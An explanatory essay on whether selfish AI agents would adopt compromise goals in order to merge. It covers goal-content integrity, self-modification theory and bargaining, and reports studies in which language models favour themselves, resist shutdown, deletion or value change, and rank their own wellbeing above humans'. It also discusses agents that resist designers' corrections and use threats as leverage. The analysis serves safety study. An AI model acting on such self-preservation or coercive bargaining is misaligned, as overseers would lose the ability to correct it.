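# Would a selfish AI agent adopt impersonal goals in order to merge with others?

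## What are selfish and impersonal goals, and what does a merger require?

In the theory of advanced AI, a merger replaces two or more agents with one agent that pursues a weighted mixture of their goals. An agent here is any system that chooses actions by ranking their likely results, and saying that it "wants" something is shorthand for that ranking. Several writers have proposed mergers as a way for powerful AI systems to settle their differences without fighting. The proposal is easiest to understand when the goals concern the world at large, such as the number of paperclips in it, and is harder to apply when the agents are selfish.

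Suppose two machines, A and B, draw on one supply of energy, and each wants energy for itself. As long as they compete, each uses part of the supply to guard its own share and raid the other's. A single agent in charge of both machines could end that waste, but it would be neither A nor B, and an agent that wants energy for itself has no obvious reason to hand its resources to a different agent. Machine A might rewrite its goal so that the merged agent could pursue it. It might also refuse, because an agent with a rewritten goal would no longer serve the goal A has now.

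### Goals that contain the word "me"

A final goal is something an agent wants for its own sake. If A collected energy only in order to compute, computing would be its final goal, but treating energy as final keeps the arithmetic short. A utility function represents final goals by giving each outcome a number, higher for outcomes the agent prefers. Not every set of preferences fits such a function. *Utility Engineering* (Mazeika, Yin et al., 2025) states the two usual conditions. Preferences must be complete, meaning that for any two outcomes the agent either prefers one or is indifferent, and transitive, meaning that an agent that prefers x to y and y to z also prefers x to z.

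An indexical goal is one whose content depends on who holds it, just as the meaning of "I" depends on who is speaking. "Energy for me" is an example. Let a(x) be the energy that machine A has in outcome x, and b(x) the energy that machine B has. If both machines have this goal, A ranks outcomes by a(x) and B ranks them by b(x). Here, "selfish goal" means an indexical goal like this and does not imply greed or malice.

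An impersonal goal ranks outcomes the same way whoever holds it. "As much energy as possible, in any machine" is impersonal, since every holder would rank outcomes by the total energy, a(x) + b(x). "Energy for machine A" is also impersonal, even though it favors one machine, because B would work to charge A if B held that goal.

Two robots can run identical programs and still have conflicting goals. Imagine two robots facing each other with a battery on the floor between them, each programmed to bring the battery to itself. "Itself" refers to a different robot in each case, so one works to move the battery to the left side of the room and the other to the right, and no outcome satisfies both. If the program instead made each robot bring the battery to the post by the door, both would push it the same way.

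### The value handshake

The best-known example of a merger comes from Scott Alexander's essay *The Hour I First Believed*. Humans build an AI whose goal is to turn the universe into paperclips, and aliens in the Andromeda galaxy build one whose goal is thumbtacks. The two AIs expand until they meet. War would use up resources on both sides, might leave the winner too weak to face a third party, and might tempt the loser to destroy everything. Both AIs are very good at prediction, so they may also know the odds of winning beforehand, say 60% for the paperclip maker. They therefore agree on a successor that values paperclips and thumbtacks in the proportion 60 to 40, and each replaces its own program with the successor's.

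Writers on AI call this a value handshake, an agreement between advanced agents to pursue a compromise goal instead of fighting. The compromise goal is a weighted sum of the agents' utility functions. A successor with this goal can use resources more efficiently than agents who simply divide the territory. Suppose a ton of matter in one region yields 10 paperclips or 2 thumbtacks, and a ton in another region yields 2 paperclips or 10 thumbtacks. If a treaty gives each agent half of both regions, a ton from each region produces a total of 6 paperclips and 6 thumbtacks. The successor makes only paperclips in the first region and only thumbtacks in the second, so it gets 10 of each from the same two tons.

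Weights of 60–40 in the sum don't necessarily produce a 60–40 split of the output, though. If every ton of matter served equally well for either product, and each extra paperclip or thumbtack counted as much as the last, a successor maximizing 0.6 × paperclips + 0.4 × thumbtacks would make only paperclips. A 60–40 mix can result if each product matters less the more of it there already is. With 0.6 × log(paperclips) + 0.4 × log(thumbtacks), for instance, the best division of the matter is exactly 60 to 40. So the thumbtack maker has to consider the shape of both utility functions before it agrees to a weight.

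The general method predates Alexander's story. In *trade or merge?*, a message to a mailing list on advanced AI, Dai (2008) compared AIs to companies, which can cooperate either by trading or by combining. Dai argued that merging should suit AIs better than it suits companies, because the new agent would need no continuing supervision. Two AIs can build a third that maximizes a weighted average of their utility functions, then transfer all their information and physical assets to it. If they disagree about the facts, the formula also averages their prior probabilities. AIs that cannot combine this way but can modify themselves could each rewrite themselves to maximize the same combined function, perhaps with a trusted third party checking the work. Dai concluded that any society of AIs may voluntarily merge into one, although self-rewriting could stall when only two blocs are left, because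 no third party would remain.

Building a third AI pools both goals and information, whereas self-rewriting pools only goals. In *AI Agents May Cooperate Better If They Don't Resemble Us*, the computer scientist Vincent Conitzer distinguishes shared goals from shared information using a network of self-driving cars, which can be seen as one agent or many. The cars can share an objective but keep their data separate, or share all their data while each acts for its own owner. Two agents that rewrite themselves to share a compromise goal are like the cars with separate data. They may still have different beliefs about the world or each other, and so undermine each other's efforts.

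### Why selfish goals break the recipe

Now put machines A and B through Dai's recipe. They build a new agent, M, and copy A's utility function into it with weight w and B's with weight 1 − w. Each function amounts to "energy for me". Inside M, "me" is M, so the sum comes to

w × (energy for M) + (1 − w) × (energy for M) = energy for M.

The weights cancel, so whatever A and B negotiated has no effect on M's goal. M has a selfish goal of its own, which benefits A and B only by luck. For example, M might run on their old hardware, so that energy for M is partly energy in those two machines. Even then, M has no reason to keep either machine running once better hardware is available.

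Self-rewriting doesn't solve the problem either. If A copies B's line, "energy for me", into its own program, "me" now refers to A, so A still wants energy only for itself. The same happens when B copies A's line, and the two keep fighting. If both instead adopt "energy for me plus energy for the other machine", their goals match at equal weights, because a(x) + b(x) and b(x) + a(x) are the same sum. At 60–40 weights, however, A would maximize 0.6a(x) + 0.4b(x) while B maximized 0.6b(x) + 0.4a(x), and they would fight again over any unit of energy that either could have.

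A selfish agent that intends to merge must therefore change its goal so that "me" refers to a fixed individual and the goal gives weight to the other party. These two changes differ greatly in how much the agent gives up.

A fixed-reference goal replaces "me" with a name or description that means the same thing whoever holds the goal, such as "energy for machine A". While A holds this goal, it acts almost exactly as it did before because it still charges the same machine, though copies of A complicate this. A comment in the online discussion *where do selfish values come from* makes the general point that a utility function over the state of the world can include concern for one particular individual's welfare, and that the agent with that function need not be that individual. The beneficiary of a goal is the body, program or person whose good the goal counts. After the merger, M makes the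 decisions, but machine A can still be a beneficiary.

The description needs some care, because "machine A" and "whatever runs A's program" refer to different things once someone scraps the machine and keeps the program. *The Role of Self-Concept In Language Models* (Hao and Ho, 2026) tested how much such a choice can matter by fine-tuning five language models to give one of five answers about what "I" refers to, among them the model's weights (the numbers that training produces) and the process now running. The training dialogues contained no preferences or value judgments. Models that had learned "I am my weights" rejected a proposal to delete those weights 45 percentage points more often than the original models did. Yet they approved their own shutdown in 74% of answers when an identical system would take over, against 18% when the replacement was unrelated. Models that had learned "I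 am this running process" approved in 11% and 5% of answers in the same two cases. The models were choosing in written scenarios with nothing at stake, but the description changed whether they treated the same event as a loss.

A's real sacrifice is giving weight to the other party. With the references fixed, the compromise goal is w × a(x) + (1 − w) × b(x). At equal weights, an agent with that goal will take one unit of energy out of machine A whenever doing so puts two into machine B. With its original goal, A would have fought to prevent this, and rewording the goal doesn't remove the sacrifice. The paperclip maker, which isn't selfish, makes the same kind of sacrifice when it adds thumbtacks to its goal. Once A has fixed its reference, it is in the position the paperclip maker was in before that change. Its goal is about one particular thing in the world, and it has an instrumental reason,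 which writers on AI call goal-content integrity, to protect that goal against change.

### What the two machines stand to gain

The prisoner's dilemma, a standard game in game theory, quantifies the sacrifice and the possible gain. Each machine either cooperates, by leaving the other's share of the supply alone, or defects, by raiding it. The payoffs are units of energy.

| | B cooperates | B defects |
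|---|---|---|
| **A cooperates** | A gets 3, B gets 3 | A gets 0, B gets 4 |
| **A defects** | A gets 4, B gets 0 | A gets 1, B gets 1 |

Machine A gets more by defecting whatever B does. If B cooperates, A gets 4 instead of 3, and if B defects, A gets 1 instead of 0. The same holds for B, so both defect and get 1 each, when they could have had 3 each by cooperating. Only the order of the payoffs matters for this result, so the dilemma is the same in Conitzer's version, which uses 2, 1, 3 and 0 instead of 3, 1, 4 and 0.

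Rewording the goal from "energy for me" to "energy for machine A" doesn't change the payoffs. An agent that wants energy for machine A defects for the same reasons as an agent that wants energy for itself. If both agents instead pursue the average of the two payoffs, mutual cooperation is worth 3, a lone defection 2 and mutual defection 1, so each agent does better by cooperating whatever the other does (3 against 2, or 2 against 1). The weights need not be equal. Both machines cooperate as long as the energy of each has more than a quarter of the total weight. Outside that range, the machine with less weight has no reason to agree to the shared goal. With a weight of 0.8 on A's energy, for example, the best outcome by the shared goal is for A to raid and B to submit, since 0.8 × 4 = 3.2 beats the 3 from mutual cooperation. B would then get nothing, which is less than the 1 it gets by fighting.

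An equal-weight merger therefore looks attractive even by A's current goal, because machine A ends up with 3 units instead of 1. But if only A adopts the compromise goal, it cooperates while B keeps defecting, and machine A ends up with 0.

A and B could sometimes manage with goals that are merely similar, but Conitzer has an example in which near-agreement is almost worthless. Two agents each supply part of a service and choose a quality from 0 to 100 in steps of ten. The service is only as good as its worse part. Each agent cares mainly about the overall quality, with a slight advantage for whichever supplies the lower-quality part. If both choose 100, they score 111 each, but an agent that drops to 90 scores 112. The other then does best by dropping to 80, and they keep undercutting each other until both supply 0 and score 11 each. Two agents that both maximized the sum of the scores would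 stay at 100, where the sum is 222, because if one dropped to 90 the sum would fall to 202.

### Do present AI models have selfish preferences?

Machines A and B are hypothetical, but researchers have begun to measure self-regard in real systems. Mazeika and colleagues had 23 language models choose between pairs of outcomes drawn from 500 short descriptions, such as receiving a coffee mug or stopping an attempt to shut the model down. They sampled each comparison 20 times, ten in each order, and fitted a utility function to the answers. For OpenAI's GPT-4o, the function predicted 92% of the choices not used in the fitting, compared with about 50% for random answers. The exchange rates they derived placed GPT-4o's own wellbeing above that of a middle-class American. Another, unnamed AI agent was further down the list, but still above some humans. *AI Wellbeing* (2026), from the same group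 at the Center for AI Safety, examined experiences that the model itself goes through instead of hypothetical states of the world. The review *Do bots feel bad?* (2026) stresses this difference. Across 42 models, self-reports and comparisons of past experiences had an average correlation of 0.47. In contrived settings, models chose a text that the researchers had optimized to please them over saving a human life.

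These numbers probably don't describe a goal as settled as machine A's. *LLMs Contain Multitudes* (Trhlik, O'Flynn et al., 2026) repeated the utility measurements on five models and 50 outcomes, but set the questions inside tasks such as writing a news article or a school essay. For the median pair of outcomes, the highest exchange rate across tasks was 2.47 times the lowest, and self-preservation was among the least stable subjects. When the task was a school essay, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 ranked preventing AI self-modification above preventing one death in a given world region for six of the seven regions. It did so for two regions when the task was a video script, and for none in the other tasks. Models from the same developer also differ. Anthropic's 2026 system card for Claude Mythos 5 describes that model as somewhat more willing than its predecessors to put helpfulness to the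 user above its own circumstances, while the card for Claude Sonnet 5 reports a shift the other way.

Two studies offer some evidence on whether the favouritism attaches to "me" or to a name. In *Welfare Regard in Multi-Agent Systems* (Cassel, Azarbal and Soligo, 2026), Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro treated models of their own family with more consideration than others, and Grok 4.3 did the reverse, but a reaction to the family's name could explain either result. *Extreme Self-Preference in Language Models* (Lehr, Cipperman and Banaji, 2025) gives stronger evidence. Three models paired words with model names, and each favoured its own name over its competitors'. GPT-4o's preference vanished when the researchers used the API, and the first explanation they considered was that GPT-4o did not know which model it was when accessed that way. If that is right, GPT-4o did not favour the name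 "GPT" as such, and its preference was indexical in the strict sense.

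## Why would an agent refuse to change its goals?

An agent deciding whether to adopt a new final goal can only judge the change by the goal it has now. A future self with a different goal will usually do worse by that standard, because it will put its time and resources into something else. So almost any agent, selfish or not, has a reason to keep its current goal.

The computer scientist Omohundro (2009), in *AGI-08 Talk*, imagined an agent that loves books until a random error, or a suggestion from a malicious arsonist, gives it the goal of burning them. It then works against everything it used to want. Omohundro concluded that agents able to rewrite their own programs would do so very carefully, because although a faster algorithm would improve their performance for the rest of their existence, a slight mistake in the goal could ruin it for just as long. Such agents would also want to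 state their goals explicitly, so that later versions know what their own changes should achieve. Machine A would need an explicit statement anyway to combine its goal with B's in a weighted sum.

A compromise goal adds to what an agent wants and seldom reverses it, but the argument that agents resist changes to their goals still applies. In Omohundro's *Rational agents have universal drives* (2013), a chess robot resists a change that would make it value checkers as well, because it would then play less chess.

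The philosopher Bostrom (2012) called this instrumental reason goal-content integrity in *The Superintelligent Will*. It covers final goals only. If machine A learned that it could get energy more easily from sunlight than from the shared supply, it would drop the subgoal of guarding the supply, because energy would still be what it wanted. Bostrom considered goal-content integrity more fundamental than survival for software agents. An agent that can copy itself exactly doesn't need to keep a particular body, as long as something with its goals carries on.

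### The exceptions

Neither author thought the argument held everywhere. Omohundro's talk gives three cases in which an agent would change its utility function, and the 2013 essay adds a fourth:

- The function refers to itself, as when an agent wants the utility function stored inside it to have the value zero.
- The function takes up a lot of memory, and the agent deletes parts it never expects to use.
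- The agent adds a desire for revenge and reveals it, so that others believe its threats and leave it alone.
- The agent faces an outcome very bad for its present goals, such as shutdown, and accepts a change that saves part of them.

Bostrom also has four, one of which repeats Omohundro's point about memory:

- Others can see the agent's goals, and a change would make them trust it enough to deal with it.
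- Others have preferences about what the agent's goals should be, and the agent gains by satisfying or frustrating them.
- The agent has a final goal about its own goals, such as becoming compassionate.
- Part of the utility function costs more to store or process than it is likely to be worth.

In a footnote, Bostrom mentions a milder kind of change, in which an agent restates its old goal in new terms after its picture of the world changes. Replacing "energy for me" with "energy for machine A" could be such a restatement if both phrases refer to the same thing in every situation the agent will meet.

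The exceptions about revenge, trust and defeat are the most like a merger. In each, someone else reacts to what the agent wants, and the agent uses its present goal to decide whether the reaction makes changing that goal worthwhile. Omohundro's examples include a defeated military system that would rather have its goals altered than be destroyed, and a poor system that accepts payment to promote a marketer's products. The value handshake resembles the first example, except that the thumbtack maker accepts its smaller weight before the war.

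Omohundro called such situations rare and artificial. They may be rare for a chess robot whose opponents see only its moves, but they could be common among advanced agents that can inspect one another's programs. Bostrom pointed out that agents able to change their goals flexibly and openly could use that ability to enforce deals.

### Three ways to value a change of goals

In *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*, Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016) formalized Omohundro's argument and found that it works only for an agent that evaluates its future in a particular way.

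At each time step in their model, the agent acts and then receives an observation. Its beliefs assign a probability to every possible observation, and its policy is the rule for choosing an action given any history of actions and observations. The utility function gives each step a score from 0 to 1. Each step counts for γ (gamma) times as much as the one before it, where γ is between 0 and 1. If γ is 0.9, the next step counts for 0.9 of the present one and the step after that for 0.81.

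Everitt and colleagues modeled self-modification by having the agent choose, with each action, both what to do in the world and which utility function to have at the next step. An agent that wants no change chooses the function it already has. The model lets the agent make any available change at any time, which exaggerates what real systems can do. They exaggerated deliberately, because an agent that leaves its goals alone under these conditions would also do so with fewer opportunities.

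In the formulas below, h is the history up to and including the present step, and E is the probability-weighted average over possible observations. The labels "now" and "new" mark the agent's utility function u or policy π before and after the change. V is the total value of all later steps.

A hedonistic agent scores each step with the utility function it will have by then:

value = E[ u_new(h) + γ × V_later(h, π_now) ]

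Here V_later scores each later step with whatever utility function the agent has by then. Everitt and colleagues illustrate this with an agent that plays chess through a text interface. A bug in the interface lets the agent type a command that replaces its utility function with one that always returns 1. That is the highest possible score, so no other action can beat typing the command. The agent's total is then 1 + γ + γ² + …, or 1/(1 − γ), which is 10 when γ is 0.9. From then on it has no interest in chess, although it may fight anyone who tries to restore the old function.

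If machine A were hedonistic, it would gain little from B's offer. It would score higher by installing a function that rates every outcome as perfect than by adopting any compromise goal, and it would then have no preference about how the two machines divided the energy.

An ignorant agent uses its present utility function but assumes that its present policy will go on choosing its actions, even after a rewrite:

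value = E[ u_now(h) + γ × V_now(h, π_now) ]

V_now scores later steps with the agent's present utility function. The agent expects to behave the same way however it modifies itself, so it can't tell a harmful change from no change and may ruin itself by accident. If machine A were ignorant in this way, it would accept a very low weight in a compromise goal without seeing the harm, because it would expect to keep charging machine A as before.

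A realistic agent also uses its present utility function, but it predicts that the new policy will choose its later actions:

value = E[ u_now(h) + γ × V_now(h, π_new) ]

A realistic chess player doesn't type the command. It can predict that a successor equally content with wins and losses would play badly, and it judges that successor by the number of games won.

Theorem 16 in the paper generalizes this. If an agent's initial policy is the best possible under the realistic formula, then at every later step, whatever the agent has observed, its current policy picks an action as good as the one the initial policy would have picked, judged by the original utility function.

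The proof goes one step at a time. Suppose the agent could install a new policy that would choose a worse action after some possible observation. After any other observation, the new policy would do no better than the old one, which was already the best. Because the agent gives every observation a probability above zero, the new policy is strictly worse on average than the old one. The agent therefore doesn't install it, and the same reasoning applies at the next step.

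Bill Hibbard proved in 2012 that at least one optimal policy leaves itself unmodified. Everitt and colleagues showed that every optimal policy is harmless in this sense, even if the agent breaks ties at random, but only in situations the agent reaches. They also called the good performance of realistic agents nearly tautological, since a realistic agent by definition maximizes its original utility. A drawback is that if the designers wrote the wrong utility function, a realistic agent will resist their attempts to correct it.

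An agent may still modify itself in harmless ways, such as replacing its program with a faster one, or its utility function with another that leads to equally good actions. Under the theorem, machine A could therefore adopt the fixed-reference goal "energy for machine A", provided it would act as it did before. But it seems A could not adopt a goal that gives weight to B's energy, since A would then sometimes give up energy it could have kept.

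### The assumption that a merger breaks

That apparent prohibition depends on an assumption called modification independence, which says that the probability of an observation can depend on the agent's actions in the world but not on which policies or utility functions it has installed. Everitt and colleagues described the assumption as mainly technical, and as reasonable if the agent's internals are somewhat protected from the outside. It holds in a chess game where the opponent sees only the agent's moves, because the opponent can't respond to a rewrite until it affects a move.

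The assumption also requires every utility function to ignore self-modification, which excludes an agent with final goals about its own goals. Memory takes no resources in the model. These conditions remove most of the cases Omohundro and Bostrom list in which an agent would change its goals. No one in the model can trust the agent more, fear it more or spare it because of what its program contains, so the theorem doesn't cover a merger, in which agents make a deal about their goals.

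The prisoner's dilemma between machines A and B shows how much depends on this. Suppose first that B cooperates with probability p whatever A's goal is. If A keeps its goal, it defects, and machine A gets 4 units when B cooperates and 1 when B defects:

4p + 1 × (1 − p) = 1 + 3p.

If A adopts the equal-weight compromise goal, it cooperates. Machine A then gets 3 units if B cooperates and nothing if B defects, an average of 3p. Whatever the value of p, this is exactly one unit less than if A kept its original goal, so A should refuse the change, as the theorem implies.

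Now suppose that B can read A's program and cooperates only if it finds the compromise goal there. If A keeps its goal, both machines defect and machine A gets 1. If A changes its goal, both cooperate and machine A gets 3. By the realistic formula, A should now change its goal, even though the formula still counts only energy for machine A.

The proof fails where it compares the new policy with the old one, because it averages both over the same observations, and the observations change once B responds to the new policy. Machine A still loses one unit by adopting the compromise goal for any fixed behavior by B, but it does better overall because adopting the goal changes what B does. Theorem 16 therefore gives no reason to expect that an agent would refuse to merge. It also doesn't imply that A would accept, since that depends on the terms and on how B responds.

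The realistic formula still holds without the assumption. It also explains why an agent that judges a merger by its present goal needn't refuse. A can want only energy for machine A, correctly predict that its successor will sometimes give energy away, and still end up with more for machine A by becoming that successor.

### Does rationality require an agent to keep its goals?

The argument so far assumes that a rational agent judges the future by its present goal, even though it may no longer have that goal then. In *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* (2025), the philosophers Southan, Ward and Semler deny that rationality requires this.

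The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Instrumental Rationality* (2013) defines instrumental rationality as adopting suitable means to one's ends. Southan and colleagues call this means-rationality and contrast it with ends-rationality, which is choosing one's ends on the basis of reasons. A person who spends years counting blades of grass may be perfectly means-rational if they count efficiently, even if they have no good reason to want the total.

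Southan and colleagues object that there is no time at which the supposed failure occurs. Suppose machine A drops its goal on Monday, and on Tuesday it doesn't pick up a charged battery lying beside it. Before A dropped the goal, there was no battery to pick up. By Tuesday, A has no goal that the battery would serve, so it isn't neglecting a means to any of its goals. They conclude that an agent can abandon a goal without any failure of means-rationality. They don't predict that AI systems will drop their goals, and they accept that keeping a goal usually makes it easier to achieve.

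Ends-rationality might give grounds to criticize A, for example by showing that it had good reason to keep valuing its energy. But Omohundro and Bostrom wanted an argument that works for agents with almost any goal, including pointless ones. Bostrom's orthogonality thesis holds that almost any level of intelligence can be combined with almost any final goal. If an agent wants to make paperclips for no reason, ends-rationality gives it no reason to keep wanting to.

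Critics have replied that the failure happens on Monday, when A decides to drop the goal. A still wants machine A to have energy on Tuesday, and it knows that without the goal it will leave the battery where it is. Keeping the goal is therefore a means to something A wants when it decides. If A had thrown away its only charging cable on Monday, few people would deny that it acted irrationally that day, before the battery arrived.

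Southan and colleagues answer that a goal is a special kind of means. An agent that loses its cable will fail on Tuesday at something it still wants, but an agent that loses its goal will no longer want the thing it fails to achieve. On their view, means-rationality forbids an agent to make itself fail at a goal it will still have, but allows it to give up the goal itself.

This answer works only if a goal stops mattering once the agent no longer has it, and many goals aren't like that. An agent that wants "the satisfaction of whatever I want on Tuesday" loses nothing by dropping its desire for energy. But an agent that wants "energy for machine A on Tuesday" would lose what it wanted if it dropped that goal, and it can see this in advance.

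The model of Everitt and colleagues gives another reason to doubt the objection. In that model, an agent that scores each future day by the goal it will have that day is hedonistic, and it does best by adopting a goal that nothing can frustrate. Southan and colleagues needn't accept that description, because they claim only that dropping a goal frustrates nothing. But an agent that is indifferent between keeping and dropping its goal must still have some way of valuing its future. Of the model's three formulas for doing this, only the ignorant one produces that indifference, and it does so because it wrongly predicts the agent's future behavior.

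Suppose A uses a fourth rule and counts results only while it has the goal. An agent that counted failures this way would lose nothing by dropping its goal, because no later failures would count. But machine A's goal is to increase a quantity, units of energy, and if it dropped that goal, it could not count any units produced afterward. The timing problem is therefore most serious for goals that amount to avoiding failure.

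These replies seem to save the argument for agents like A, which by definition choose actions by ranking their likely results. But they don't show that every intelligent system must work that way. A system might pursue a goal energetically and still be indifferent to losing it, and calling that system irrational wouldn't help predict its behavior. So whether an AI would protect its goals depends on how its designers or its training made it value the future.

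Philosophers who defend the claim that agents preserve their goals now tend to state it as a default. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (Tarsney 2025) gives the example of turning a paperclip maximizer into a paperclip minimizer. The change would probably lead to fewer paperclips, so a rational maximizer will by default want to prevent it. Gallow, who uses decision theory to test such claims, lists preserving one's desires among the means that other writers have proposed as useful for many ends.

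Tarsney's own proofs concern power, which he defines as the range of results an agent can bring about or make more or less probable. Staying alive and gathering information normally widen that range, or at least don't narrow it, so he can treat both as forms of power. He doesn't treat goal preservation this way, because the agents in his model are certain that their utility functions will never change. Goal preservation also isn't obviously a form of power in this sense. If someone turns a paperclip maximizer into a minimizer, the machine can still do everything it could do before, but it will make different choices.

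A merger changes both which results an agent can bring about and how it chooses among them. Against a hostile B, machine A can bring about only two results in the prisoner's dilemma, 1 unit of energy each or 0 for itself and 4 for B. A merged agent that controls both machines can bring about all four results, so it has more power than A had alone, but it chooses by the compromise goal. If that goal weights the two machines' energy equally, the merged agent picks 3 units each. If A's energy has less than a quarter of the weight, it picks 0 for A and 4 for B. A then gets less than the 1 unit it could have had without merging, even though the merged agent is more powerful.

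### What a selfish agent would be protecting

If Southan and colleagues are right, machine A could accept even that merger without being irrational, because no agent would still have A's old goal afterwards. Refusing a good merger would be harder to defend. If A turned down the equal-weight terms, it would still want energy on Tuesday and would have less than it could have had. If merging was the only way to get more, A would have failed to take a necessary means to a goal it still had. The timing problem therefore removes a reason to refuse bad mergers but not the reason to accept good ones. According to the critics, A should judge both mergers by its present goal, accepting the good terms and refusing the bad ones.

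For a selfish agent, though, the present goal doesn't settle the comparison until "me" is defined for after the change. The paperclip maker doesn't have this problem, because a paperclip counts the same whoever makes it. If "me" refers to machine A, the equal-weight merger is better than fighting. But "me" could also refer to whatever agent has A's present final goals. No such agent exists after the merger, so "me" gets nothing, however much energy machine A gets, and fighting for a single unit is better.

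Bostrom's remarks on software agents make this second reading somewhat plausible. If agents can trade memories, download skills and move between bodies, their final values may be the best way to tell one from another over time, and keeping the same goals would then be a key part of survival. A selfish agent that identified itself by its goals would treat a merger as its own death. Getting more energy for machine A couldn't make up for that, because the agent wouldn't count any of it as energy for "me". The same agent might refuse even to reword its goal slightly, from "energy for me" to "energy for machine A".

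Selfish agents can therefore have two reasons to refuse. The first is goal-content integrity, which also applies to the paperclip maker and which a good enough offer can outweigh. The second applies only to agents that identify themselves by their goals, and no amount of energy offered would overcome it. The experiments by Hao and Ho suggest that training can change how an agent describes itself, so a designer who wanted selfish agents to be able to merge would have reason to settle that description before the agents meet.

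An agent could also have a reason to refuse that doesn't depend on means-rationality. If a machine has wellbeing, a change of goals might leave it worse off whether or not it still cares. A person who takes a drug that removes all concern for their own health can still fall ill, and we can say that taking it was a mistake for them. This could give a selfish agent grounds to refuse a bad merger even if Southan and colleagues are right about the timing, but only if the agent has wellbeing.

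Studies from 2025 and 2026 suggest that some current language models resist changes to their values, but many do not. Their resistance often depends on how the researchers present the situation.

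## When is merging worth more than the goals given up?

Machine A should adopt a compromise goal only if it expects the change to bring about more of what it wants now than keeping its goal would. Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström (2020), in *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Strong Orthogonality Thesis*, apply this test to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can handle most kinds of task at least as well as people can. They think three conditions account for most cases in which such an agent would want a new utility function:

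1. By its old utility function, the agent expects to do better if it changes.
2. The agent cares how other agents will treat it.
3. Other agents can see at least part of its utility function.

Miller and colleagues' first condition is that merging is worth more to the agent than the goals it gives up. They expect this to hold only when the other two conditions do. Others must be able to help or harm the agent, or it has no reason to please them, and they must be able to see its goals, or it gets no credit for changing them.

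Miller and colleagues argue that replacing its utility function is sometimes an agent's best option, even judged by the function it gives up. One objection is that the agent could get the same benefit without the replacement. Call A's present utility function U, and the best behavior by U's standard π. If a different function U′ led A to behave in some other way, π′, that scored higher by U, then π wasn't the best behavior after all, and A could switch to π′ and keep U. They reply that in some situations π′ includes replacing U. In their example, a villain with a brain scanner will shoot the agent, and then wreck everything it values, unless it changes its utility function. Pretending to have changed won't help, because the villain looks at the function itself. Machine A is in the same position if B can read its program.

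A change can pass this test without being cooperative. In one of Miller and colleagues' examples, two agents must agree how to split $100 or get nothing. If one visibly rewrites itself to find any share below $80 unbearable, it will probably get $80, unless both do this, in which case neither gets anything. In another example, a paperclip maximizer that expects to meet enemies makes itself hate green paperclips. The enemies then make green paperclips to hurt it, so the universe contains more paperclips. A compromise goal therefore has to beat both A's present goal and any other goal A could adopt and reveal.

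### Three ways to divide the energy

Suppose A and B compete for 100 units of energy, and each values its share at the square root of the number of units it gets. Each extra unit is then worth less than the one before. For example, 25 units are worth 5, and 100 units are worth only 10.

If the machines fight, the war destroys 40 units and each side has an even chance of taking the other 60. The winner's share is worth √60, or about 7.75, and the loser gets nothing, so each machine's expected value is half that, or 3.87. If they trade, they use 10 units to police the agreement and keep 45 each. If they merge, building and checking the new agent takes 2 units, and a compromise goal with equal weights gives each machine 49. Merging uses fewer units than trading here because, as Dai said, a contract needs continuing enforcement, while a new agent needs checking only once.

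| | Energy left | Machine A's share | Value to A |
|---|---|---|---|
| War | 60 | 60 or 0, with equal chances | 3.87 |
| Policed trade | 90 | 45 | 6.71 |
| Merger at equal weights | 98 | 49 | 7.00 |

War is by far the worst option, only partly because of the energy it burns. Each side gets 30 units on average, but a certain 30 would be worth 5.48, so the uncertainty alone lowers war's value by 1.61. Even a war that burned nothing would give each side only an even chance of 100 units, worth 5 on average.

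Two sides can also gain from compromise when they care most about different things. Tomasik's *Gains from Trade through Compromise* describes a race to control the first AGI between deep ecologists, who want to preserve wild ecosystems, and animal welfarists, who want to end the suffering in them. Each side has a 50% chance of winning and values victory at 100, so the expected value of racing is 50 for each. But the ecologists may care more about large animals and the variety of species than about the number of insects. The two sides could then agree to remove the 60% of suffering animals that matter least to the ecologists, and each might get 60 for certain.

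That gain exists because the two sides value different things. Machines A and B want the same energy, so they can gain only by avoiding waste and risk. But avoiding risk may matter a lot to selfish agents. Tomasik compares a compromise to insurance and expects many egoists to want it badly. An egoist who mainly wants one immortal copy of herself, or a few more as backups, would much rather have a guaranteed small share of the universe than a small chance at all of it.

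### Which weights would both machines accept?

A and B might not settle on equal weights. Let w be the weight on A's utility, so that B's has weight 1 − w. The merged agent then maximizes

w√a + (1 − w)√b, where a + b = 98.

It shifts energy toward machine A until one more unit would add the same amount to the sum on either side. An extra unit adds about w/(2√a) if A gets it and (1 − w)/(2√b) if B does. Setting these equal gives

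a/b = (w/(1 − w))².

Because the weight is squared, a modest change in it greatly affects the shares. At a weight of 0.6, machine A gets about 68 units and machine B about 30.

If the alternative is war, A accepts any share above 15 units, since √15 is 3.87. When A has 15 units and B has 83, the formula gives a weight of about 0.30. By symmetry, both accept any weight between about 0.30 and 0.70. If the alternative is trade, each needs at least 45 units, and the range shrinks to between about 0.48 and 0.52 because merging saves only 8 units compared with trade.

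Tomasik suggests that shares should roughly follow each side's odds of winning a fight. To pick an exact split, he uses the Nash bargaining solution, which maximizes the product of the two sides' gains over fighting. With even odds, that means equal weights. If machine A instead had an 80% chance of winning, it would expect 6.20 from fighting and B would expect 1.55. Both would accept any weight on A's goals from about 0.45 to 0.86. The Nash solution would be about 0.62, which would give A about 71 of the 98 units.

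Even an agent that is certain to win a war may want to merge. A would get 60 units from winning, so it would do better in a merger that gave it any weight above about 0.56. B would agree because it would otherwise get nothing. Miller and colleagues expect an agent far stronger than its neighbors to keep its utility function. In this example, that holds only if conquest destroys less than the 2 units a merger uses up.

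The weight depends on what each side would get without a deal, so an agent can also gain by making that outcome worse for the other side. Suppose A visibly alters itself so that it would destroy the whole supply if it lost the war. B then expects nothing from fighting, while A still expects 3.87. The Nash weight on A's utility rises from 0.50 to about 0.58, and A's share rises from 49 units to about 65, even though A never carries out the threat. Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise*, an essay on whether bargaining could lead to a very good future, treats such threats as a serious danger because whoever makes them can extract resources from others, and carrying out even a few could destroy much of what bargaining had gained.

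### Does what the merged agent does for A still count?

All these figures depend on energy from the merged agent being worth as much to A's old goal as energy A obtained for itself, which may be false for a selfish goal. Let q be the probability that what the merged agent does for A still counts under the old goal. At equal weights, the merger is worth 7q to A. It beats war only if 7q is more than 3.87, which requires q to be above 0.55, and it beats trade only if 7q is more than 6.71, which requires q to be above 0.96.

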